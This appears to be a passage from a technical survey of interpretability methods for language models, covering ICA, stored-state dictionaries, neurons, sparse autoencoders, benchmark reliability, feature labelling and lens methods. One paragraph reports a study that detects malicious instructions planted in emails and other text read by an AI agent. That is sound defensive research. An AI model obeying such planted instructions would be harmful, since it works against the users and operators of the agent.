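ICA scores have a sign, and the positive and negative sides of a component can respond to different things. Every component also gets a score on every token, so the code is not sparse. A reader usually looks at the few components with the largest absolute scores. In Qwen 3.5 2B, the starting vectors for "king" and "queen" both score highly on a component for royalty. "Queen" also scores highly on one for women and one for the letter Q, while "king" scores highly on one for the letter K. Annotators could give usable labels to most components in a random sample.

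The method's main limit is that it can't find more components than the hidden state has dimensions, so in the worked example it could return at most two directions for the three features. It can also fail to converge. When Liu and Han applied FastICA to unnormalised states from GPT-2 Small, only 2 of the 12 layers met the standard criterion, which requires every component to stabilise. When they divided each state by its length and accepted a layer once 95 percent of its components were stable, 10 layers passed. For the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

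### A dictionary of stored hidden states

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build the dictionary from hidden states that the model produced on real text, instead of learning directions. The algorithm tries to rebuild each state in a sample from the dictionary so far. If the error exceeds a chosen limit, it scales the state to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. A lower limit gives a larger dictionary.

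ITDA decodes a state with matching pursuit, which picks the entry with the largest inner product, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left until it has used a set number of entries. In the worked example, it picks d₃ with a weight of 2.0. Subtracting that contribution leaves nothing, which keeps d₁ and d₂ out of the code, as the threshold did for the SAE.

Matching pursuit can still go wrong when two overlapping features are active together. The state 1·d₁ + 2·d₃ is (2.2, 1.6), and d₃ again has the largest inner product, 2.6. Subtracting 2.6·d₃ removes too much and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The next steps give d₁ a weight of 0.64 and d₂ a weight of −0.48. The reconstruction is exact, but the code includes d₂, which was not in the original sum. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the weights after each choice, and in this example it recovers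 the correct weights, 1 and 2, in two steps. Leask and colleagues describe plain matching pursuit in their text but name the orthogonal variant in their training algorithm.

Every ITDA entry is labeled with the token and text that produced it, but the label only sometimes indicates what the entry responds to. In Llama 3.1 70B, one entry comes from the token "surprising" and responds to words about surprise. Another comes from the token "a" but responds to offers of help, especially with students' homework, which was the topic of the original text. A stored hidden state contains everything the model represented at that token, and the label does not show which part other states share.

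### The model's own neurons

A language model also contains a dictionary that needs no fitting. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If *g* stands for the activations and *w* for the fixed vectors, the block's contribution is

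$$m = g_1 w_1 + g_2 w_2 + \dots + g_n w_n$$

This has the same form as a sparse code, but it is exact, and the model computes the weights. It covers only part of the hidden state, because *h* also contains the token's starting vector and the output of every attention block.

This dictionary is readable only if each neuron has a coherent meaning. Cammarata argues that neurons usually do, and that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons coming to respond to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the preliminary audits behind the 90 percent estimate, about 2 to 4 percent of neurons remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations an audit includes.

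Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds instead of what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two texts with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron contributes the name "John" (the tool is "John the Ripper"). An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not include the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reader could interpret contributions from different layers in a similar way.

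Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. They kept the most important units at their normal values, set the others to their averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, similar to the number of SAE features needed for MLP outputs. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which combine the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the necessary set about 100 times smaller than using those coordinates.

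A set of 200 neurons is small for a task, but a neuron-based reading of a single token is not necessarily short. When Tigges and colleagues switched off weak neurons, they kept the 320 strongest out of 4,096 in each layer's selected experts (the parts of the MLP that process a given token). According to inneratom-ai, they also left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, intact. An SAE with 20 to 200 active features gives a much shorter list for the whole hidden state, but it introduces a reconstruction error and requires training a dictionary.

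### Costs and benchmark results

The methods differ enormously in the computing resources they need. Gemma Scope is a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. According to Liu and Han, it required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The largest SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model have almost 5 billion parameters each.

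| Method | Dictionary | Reading of one state | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Learned directions, usually more than the state has dimensions | Typically 20 to 200 positive weights | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE in Gemma Scope |
| ICA | Non-Gaussian directions, at most one per dimension | A signed score for every component | 1 million hidden states per layer |
| ITDA | Stored hidden states | A fixed number of weights, almost all positive | About 1.2 million tokens |
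| Neurons | Output vectors of the MLP blocks | Activations in every layer, often hundreds that matter | None |

Leask and colleagues needed an average of 8 minutes to build an ITDA dictionary for GPT-2 Small, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an SAE. They could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, at a time when the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion. However, ITDA is often less accurate than SAEs. On the Pythia models, its reconstructions preserved predictions better than the oldest type of SAE but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B they were much worse than the available SAEs.

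SAEBench is the standard suite for comparing dictionaries on more than reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues used it to evaluate over 200 SAEs on eight measures. One is sparse probing, which uses dictionary features as the probe's inputs. RAVEL tests whether changing some features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as world news, and checks that a probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes do not. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one that confuses profession with gender, and checks whether removing the gender features corrects the bias.

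Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other types. This is good evidence against choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone. But two of the five measures were TPP and SCR, and Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody should use either to evaluate SAEs.

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, repeated each measurement five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, and a single comparison could distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differed by at least 0.083. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs received more training, as if training made them worse. On synthetic data with known features, SCR scores for large removals were higher for SAEs that were further from the true features.

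Sparse probing and RAVEL's overall score were more reliable, so there is still a case for Matryoshka SAEs. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Most measures still could not distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four close variants three times each, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

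The same audit affects how the ICA results should be read. Liu and Han report that a few ICA components were about as useful for sparse probing as a few features from public SAEs, and more useful than ITDA entries or the directions of greatest variance. They also report that ICA beat public SAEs on TPP when a small or medium number of features was removed. TPP is especially noisy when few features are removed, because the scores are close to zero, and Liu and Han warn against relying on it alone. The probing result is therefore stronger evidence that ICA finds useful directions. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

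### Why two dictionaries can disagree

In the worked example, removing d₃ from the dictionary changes the reading from one feature to two. The state is then read as 1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Two dictionaries can therefore give different features for the same state, both with no reconstruction error.

How finely a dictionary divides a concept depends partly on how many features it has. A small dictionary may have a single feature for a concept where a larger one has several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. In Chanin's example, a dictionary might represent the presence of the letter L in a text with one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues evaluated range from 16,000 to 1 million features, so they differ enough in size for splitting to occur.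 A split may still reflect a real distinction. Cammarata trained versions of a vision model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons themselves became more specific as the model grew. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

A dictionary can also be too small to include a concept. Chanin's synthetic data contain 16,384 true features, but the SAEs have room for only 4,096. If each slot learns one feature, starting with the most common, the other 12,288 are missing from the dictionary, and a reading can't list them even when they are present in the state.

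Feature absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary appears to contain the missing concept. It happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the model represents a pig as the sum of a mammal direction *m* and a pig-specific direction *p*, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. A dictionary with separate features for *m* and *p* uses two features to represent a pig, with weights that sum to 2. If the second feature instead points along *m* + *p*, that feature alone is enough, with a weight of √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries rebuild the state exactly, but the second has the lower loss.

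As a result, the "mammal" feature is active for dogs and whales but not for pigs. A reader who checks it on a few animals would take it for a general mammal feature, then wrongly conclude from its inactivity on pigs that the model does not represent a pig as a mammal. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case, a hypothetical feature for words beginning with S that fails on an arbitrary 5 percent of them. Training for sparsity encourages these gaps, so better optimisation of the same loss would not remove them. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on SAEBench's absorption measure, which fits their design, since the smallest dictionary has little room for narrow features and must use general ones.

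Different methods also find different features. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the closest SAE direction in the same layer, measured by cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). From the components they had already sampled in each of three models, they picked those with the lowest, middle and highest match. The lowest cosines were 0.08 to 0.10, the middle ones 0.42 to 0.44 and the highest 0.68 to 0.75. In the three cases with the lowest match, the SAE feature was inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest. SAEs and ICA share some structure, but neither set of features is simply a larger or smaller version of the other.

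Finally, a reading leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses, which is 27 percent of the variance for the Gemma SAE with about 20 active features. The missing part may affect the model's behavior, so Arora and colleagues treated the SAE's error term as a separate unit when they searched for the components responsible for verb agreement. Including the error makes the account more faithful but no easier to read, because the error has no label.

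### Features that last longer than one token

Some of this missing information concerns the earlier text. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, ignoring how neighbouring tokens are related. Luo and colleagues argue that a topic or style lasts for many tokens, so such an SAE may favour features for individual words.

An SAE that reads each hidden state separately can still pick up context, because with left-only attention each state already draws on earlier tokens. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a model needs before an ICA component reappears among the 15 strongest at a token. For many components, the token itself or a short phrase was enough, but others needed more than the 11 tokens the test allowed. The question is whether SAE training makes good use of such lasting information.

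Luo and colleagues first looked at ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature had been active, later hidden states still pointed more strongly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so it depends partly on continuity across the text. They then added a weighted copy of an earlier token's features to the reconstruction of a later token's hidden state. This removed part of the error when the earlier features came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled text. A standard SAE's error therefore contains some information about earlier text.

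Their Persistent SAE gives each feature a memory. The encoder computes a sparse weight *a* for the current token as usual, but the decoder uses a carried value *c*, which combines that weight with the value from the previous token:

$$c_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\, c_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \rho_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Each feature *j* has its own persistence ρ, learned during training. With ρ = 0, the feature depends only on the current token. With ρ = 0.9, a single activation of strength 10 contributes 1.0 at first, 0.9 one token later, and about half its initial value after seven tokens. At the maximum of 0.999, the contribution takes almost 700 tokens to halve. Earlier designs reserved a fixed group of features for long-lasting information, whereas here training sets each feature's persistence according to how much it helps reconstruction.

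The memory reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. Persistent SAEs explained 93 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M and 73 percent in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 94 and 73 percent for BatchTopK. This comparison somewhat favours persistent SAEs, because their decoder can use more non-zero values than the roughly 20 available to the others. When Luo and colleagues limited it to the same 20, reconstruction accuracy was still within the range of standard SAEs.

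Training gave most features a low persistence, and these responded to local patterns, such as particular letters. The small group with the highest persistence tracked broader subjects. In sequences spliced from exam questions on different subjects, a probe using only the most persistent features could identify the current subject almost as well as one using only features chosen with subject labels. But the persistent features were harder to describe. Automatic descriptions of the most persistent 1 percent scored 0.84 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the least persistent half.

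Luo and colleagues also tested whether the features could help detect malicious instructions in text read by an AI agent. They ran records of the agent reading emails and other material, some of which contained such instructions, through Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained at the end of the suspicious passage could detect the instructions from the fast features or from a standard SAE, but its accuracy fell towards chance as the text continued. With the slow features, a clearer signal remained up to 350 tokens later. Shifting Gemma's hidden state along the slow features' directions also changed its answer about whether the text contained an attack more than shifts based on the other features did. Gemma only processed the agent's records, so the result does not show that these features influenced the agent.

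The SAE's memory makes a single hidden state harder to read, because the carried value at a token depends on what the SAE computed at earlier tokens and can remain high after the model's own state has stopped carrying the information. Luo and colleagues suggest that the lasting signal comes both from this memory and from new activations of the same features. Only the new activations are evidence about the current hidden state. Someone who wants to know what the model represents at one token should therefore read the sparse weight *a* and treat the carried value *c* as a summary of the text so far.

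## How features get their names and how the names are tested

An SAE's reading of a hidden state is a list such as 0.9 for feature 1203 and 0.4 for feature 877. A person can't interpret the list until each feature has a label, and inaccurate labels make the interpretation inaccurate. Since dictionaries can have more than a million features, a language model usually writes the labels, and a second model tests them.

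### From examples to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model they were studying on 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to another model, Llama 3.1 70B. They marked the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the passage. Llama then wrote a short description of the feature. One feature was active in "were forced to retreat", "quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

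Some features don't get a name because they never activate in the sample text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent were inactive throughout a sample of 256-token stretches. With 1,024-token stretches, the share fell to 5 percent.

The label also depends on which passages the labelling model sees. Suppose a feature is most active on "Paris" and moderately active on other capitals. The ten strongest examples might all contain "Paris", which would make the label too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone were concise and specific but often missed the feature's weaker activations. Labels written from random samples covered more of these but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Taking examples from every tenth of the activation range could make the label too vague.

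Short excerpts also leave out earlier text. Liu and Han found that ICA components with heavier-tailed scores tend to need less preceding text (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). Many of these components respond to one word or a short phrase, which is visible in any excerpt. This may explain an earlier finding that heavy-tailed features get better interpretability scores. A dictionary can therefore get a high average score by containing many simple word detectors.

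### Scoring a label

Researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's behaviour on text that the labelling model did not see. The main tests differ in what they give the second model:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token from the label | Correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | Accuracy |
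| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | Accuracy |
| Embedding | Turn the label and the passages into vectors and compare them | How well similarity separates active from inactive passages |
| Generation | Write new text that fits the label | How strongly that text activates the feature |

Simulation is the oldest and most expensive of these. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. Detection and fuzzing are most informative together, because a label that names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can still do well on fuzzing but will score lower on detection. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar contrast between generation, which penalises labels that are too broad,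 and detection, which penalises those that are too narrow.

As with probes, the result depends on the negative examples, here the inactive passages. For example, a feature might be active only on the word "court" in legal documents but have the label "legal text". In a test with 50 active and 50 random inactive passages, the label fits all 50 active ones and perhaps two of the others, so accuracy is 98 percent. If the inactive passages are instead legal documents without the word "court", the label fits all 100 passages, and accuracy drops to 50 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive passages, in which a feature with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, and has two models from different developers test each other's labels.

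Even a good test of one feature can miss problems that involve several. *DECODE* (2026) makes this point about feature absorption. A "mammal" feature that does not activate on pigs can still look coherent, so scoring each feature separately does not reveal the gap. A label may also fit features it was not written for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* lists a test for this and treats every description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour.

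A feature can have a simple description and still score low. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. For such features they propose intervention scoring, which changes the feature while the model writes and measures how much this raises the probability a second model assigns to the label, given the resulting text.

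A plain English label can also be unclear about what it covers. "Color" could mean the exact word, its variants, or particular colors such as red and blue. Boggust and colleagues write labels in a small formal language that separates these cases. A *symbol* matches only the string "color", a *lexeme* also matches "colors" and "coloring", and a *field* matches the names of colors. A *context* restricts any of them, so a label could cover "Green Party" but not "green apple". On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these labels were about as accurate as plain English ones. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for a version of the Paulo method.

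### A hand audit of 150 components

Liu and Han had people write and test the labels for their ICA components. They drew 50 components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. An annotator read the strongest examples for each component and, if the pattern was unclear, weaker and opposite-sign examples too. The annotator then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not, and revised the label until it fitted.

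The annotators gave usable labels to 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of those labels. Another seven were low-confidence labels that explain only part of the component's behaviour. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to a particular word, such as "after", "very" or "without". Others tracked phrases, letters, sentence structure or subject matter.

A second expert then examined the 127 high-confidence labels, wrote new pairs of prompts for each, and scored the label from 0 to 10. The result was 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none rejected, with 112 scoring at least 8. These are the first annotator's prompts for a component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, labelled "Gaming language":

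| Beginning of the prompt | Should activate it? | Score | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up ..." | Yes | +21.5 | 1 |
| "If the tank does not kite during the second phase ..." | Yes | +16.4 | 1 |
| "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived ..." | No | +0.2 | 634 |
| "If the manager does not delegate during the busiest part ..." | No | −0.3 | 471 |

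The score of 16.4 comes from the word "by" in "overwhelmed by the damage". "By" has nothing to do with games, so the component must draw on earlier words. Sentence structure alone is not enough to produce the score, because the contrasting prompts have the same structure. But those prompts also replace all the gaming vocabulary, so the four prompts can't show whether the component responds to a discussion of games or only to recent words such as "jungler" and "tank". A note about a leaking fish tank would test this better.

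The second expert knew each label before writing the prompts, so the audit tested labels only against the counterexamples that person thought of. A supported label could also be much too broad. One component's label, "Scientific research, Citation", scored 9 out of 10, but the expert revised it to "scientific reference-title final period". Someone who sees the first label in a reading would conclude that the model represents the topic of science, when the component may only mark a full stop in a bibliography.

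The audit is good evidence that people can form testable descriptions of most ICA components. It did not apply the same protocol to SAE features or random directions, so it does not show whether ICA components are easier to label than either.

### Labels that overstate meaning

Liu and Han also checked a few labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. One Gemma feature was labeled "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who is passionate about cars and football. Liu and Han suggest that the feature responds to gendered narrative. The original label looks incomplete, but the new one also needs further testing, because changing the hobbies lowered the activation more than changing the pronoun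 did.

Many features with abstract labels respond mostly to particular words. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features rebuild the hidden states of common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent rebuild those of common two-token sequences. In layer 8, 76 percent of the features were active on at least one token presented without context.

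They attribute this to the training data. Some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others, and the last few tokens already determine much of a hidden state, even in deeper layers. An SAE can therefore reduce its reconstruction error by memorising the states that common sequences produce. To prevent this, Dooms and Wilhelm give the decoder a table with one vector per token:

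$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + v_t + a_1 d_1 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Here *v* is the table entry for the current token *t*. The table supplies what the token alone predicts, so the features can represent the context. In these SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of features were active on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, adding the table to a TopK SAE raised average complexity from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, where 1 means a single token. The researchers stress that 20 features is a small sample.

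A feature for a single token adds little to a reading, because the reader can already see the token. It becomes a problem only when someone labels it as something deeper.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether "reasoning features" are correctly named. Other researchers had looked for such features by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on ordinary text, but written-out reasoning also contains more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down". Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text and found the tokens that activated each one most strongly. They then inserted a few of those tokens, such as three single tokens or two pairs, into ordinary web text.

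This clearly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, 23 to 66 percent of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. A large effect suggests that the words account for much of what the feature detects, while a small one means the feature may also detect something else.

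For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects. Gemini then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. It classified none of the 248 features it examined as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "We are given" or "I need to figure out". To count as genuine, a feature had to survive up to ten rounds of this search for counterexamples, and few labels of any kind might pass such a test. The researchers also say that a model could spread reasoning over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

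They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose that hidden states during reasoning have a component of 1 along the direction for a cue word such as "wait". The rest of what distinguishes these states also has length 1, but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 along each. If the dictionary contains all 101 directions and the sparsity penalty λ is 0.3, the best weight for each is its true value minus 0.15, or zero if that would be negative. The cue gets a weight of 0.85 and the other directions get zero, so only the "wait" feature is active, even though half of the state's squared length lies along the other directions.

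### Word form or word meaning?

Words with several meanings make it possible to separate the two. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank looks as if it mixes unrelated concepts, which researchers often take as a sign of superposition. It might simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activations of MLP neurons for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

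| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

If neurons mainly followed meaning, synonyms would produce more similar activations than two senses of one word. The opposite was true in all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, Llama 2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. To express the size of the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa divide it by the full range between the most and least similar kinds of pair:

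$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

*R* is 0 if form and meaning contribute equally and 1 if form accounts for everything. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so meaning contributes more with depth but still less than form.

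SAEs did not remove the effect. For words with two senses, 18 to 36 percent of the active features responded about equally to both. In GPT-2, a dictionary with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000. Left-only attention may explain part of this, since the words that show which sense is meant often come later. However, two models with two-sided attention also showed more overlap for word form than for meaning.

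Neuronpedia described feature 5132 in a GPT-2 dictionary as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa found that it was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs and did not distinguish between the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes word form. The label is clearly wrong, but the feature can't identify a particular word either, because it is active on so many unrelated ones. It may have no meaning that a short label could capture.

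### Labels from the model's weights

All the labels so far start from text that activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without running either on any text. They compute two scores for every token *t* in the vocabulary:

$$\text{input score} = w \cdot x_t \qquad\qquad \text{output score} = \text{norm}(d) \cdot u_t$$

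In the first formula, *w* holds the weights the encoder uses to detect the feature, and *x* is the token's starting vector. A high score means the token tends to activate the feature. In the second formula, *d* is the feature's direction, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and *u* is the vector the model uses to score the token as a possible next word. A high output score means the feature makes the token more probable. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the tokens with the highest output scores include "Trust", "trusted" and "distrust".

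Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are spelled similarly, the tokens' vectors point in similar directions, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By output scores, an average of 24 percent of features met all three criteria in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The method gives no token-based meaning to the remaining features, roughly three quarters of the total.

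The share of features that pass depends on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. In the 9B model, 50 percent of features passed all three tests with looser thresholds and 10 percent with stricter ones. The tests also favour families of words with similar spellings. A feature for gaming discourse might promote "jungler", "boss" and "healer", and would probably fail because these words are spelled so differently, so a feature that fails is not necessarily meaningless.

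The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers have a clear output reading, but more than half do in the last layer. Input readings become rarer with depth and are negligible after the first third of the model. Labels based on what activates a feature are therefore likely to work better in early layers, and labels based on what it promotes in late layers. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, both kinds of reading are most common in the first and last layers.

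To check the output readings, Liu and Deng ran the model on the text where a feature was most active, set the feature to zero, and measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. They compared this with the change from removing a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of nearly the same length. In the 16 layers they tested, across two models, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.13 or less for the non-semantic feature. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides the token's odds by about 2.2.

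The test confirms that the projection predicts a real effect on the token it names. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since nobody expected the other feature to affect that token. The test also does not check the input readings.

Some of the features without a token reading affect attention instead. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention block to see whether it changes which positions a token attends to or how much attention the token attracts. Removing features that seemed specialised in directing attention changed the affected attention weights far more than removing a comparable feature. The median ratio between the two changes was between 43 and 2,161 for features that change what a token attends to, and between 9 and 37 for features that attract attention. A label such as "directs attention to the subject of the sentence" might suit such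 a feature better than any list of words.

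## Turning a hidden state into words

Liu and Deng name a feature by the words it makes more probable. The same calculation works on a whole hidden state, and then a reader needs neither a dictionary nor labels. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens. It treats a state from a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

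Here $W_U$ is the model's final scoring matrix, "norm" is the rescaling just before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is a list of tokens, ranked by how strongly the model would predict each one if it skipped the remaining layers.

The logit lens works only at layers where directions already have the same meaning as at the end of the network. This is roughly true of late layers, because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, but in earlier layers the lists of tokens are often noise. In 2023, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues addressed this with the tuned lens, which transforms the state before scoring, using a matrix and a constant vector fitted for each layer. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Future Lens*, published the same year by Pal, Sun and colleagues, predicted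 tokens at later positions from a single state.

Matching the final prediction is a poor goal for someone who wants to know what a state contains now. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "red" after working out an unstated step, "Mars":

| Lens | Top words, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
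| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38 percent of the depth onwards |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, and an early state often contains enough clues for it to guess what kind of word that will be. "Mars" does appear in some of its lists, but below likely outputs. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely uses the state. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

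### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the method that the Anthropic researchers developed for that study. Suppose someone changes one coordinate of a hidden state very slightly and lets the model run on. Every coordinate of the final-layer state shifts a little in response, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these responses. The researchers computed it for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each and averaged the results into one matrix per layer:

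$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \text{ over texts, positions } t \text{ and positions } t' \ge t$$

A Jacobian from a single text would mix the concept with how that text uses it. For example, a small push along a direction for France might raise the score of "Paris" by 2 in a prompt about capitals, and the scores of "French", "Europe" and "euro" by 2 each in prompts about languages, continents and currencies, respectively. If the push also raises "France" by 1 in all four prompts, the average effect is 1 for "France" and only 0.5 for each of the other words. Averaging therefore favors the word that the direction tends to make the model output across contexts.

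The lens applies this matrix to the state and then proceeds like the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would be the logit lens. Each token has its own row of $W_U J_\ell$, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. A state scores highly for "Mars" if it extends far along the "Mars" direction.

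The tuned lens and the J-lens both use one linear map per layer, but they derive it differently. The tuned lens learns which outputs usually accompany a state, including results that the model computes only in later layers. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the causal effect of a small change in the state on the output.

The researchers tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens recovered these words best in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for rhymes, typing errors and multilingual prompts. On the two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction from the state changed the output about twice as much as removing the matching direction from either of the other lenses. Averaging over as few as ten texts was enough for the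 J-lens to beat both. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which fits its purpose. Every target word was a single token, so the scores don't measure how often the lens misses concepts that have no single-token word.

### A sparse code made of words

Because the directions for related words overlap, a ranked list is often redundant. The researchers therefore also decompose the state into a few word directions:

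$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The researchers find the words and weights with gradient pursuit, which is similar to ITDA's matching pursuit but readjusts the earlier weights after choosing each word. They call the set of all vectors that such sums can produce the J-space. A state's J-space component is the sum closest to that state.

They usually allow at most 25 words because, at a typical token in the middle layers, adding a 26th word improves the fit no more than adding another random direction would. The features in a dictionary of words come with names, but they cover very little of the state. In the middle layers, the word directions never explained more than 10 percent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained, whereas SAEs with about 20 active features captured most of the variance.

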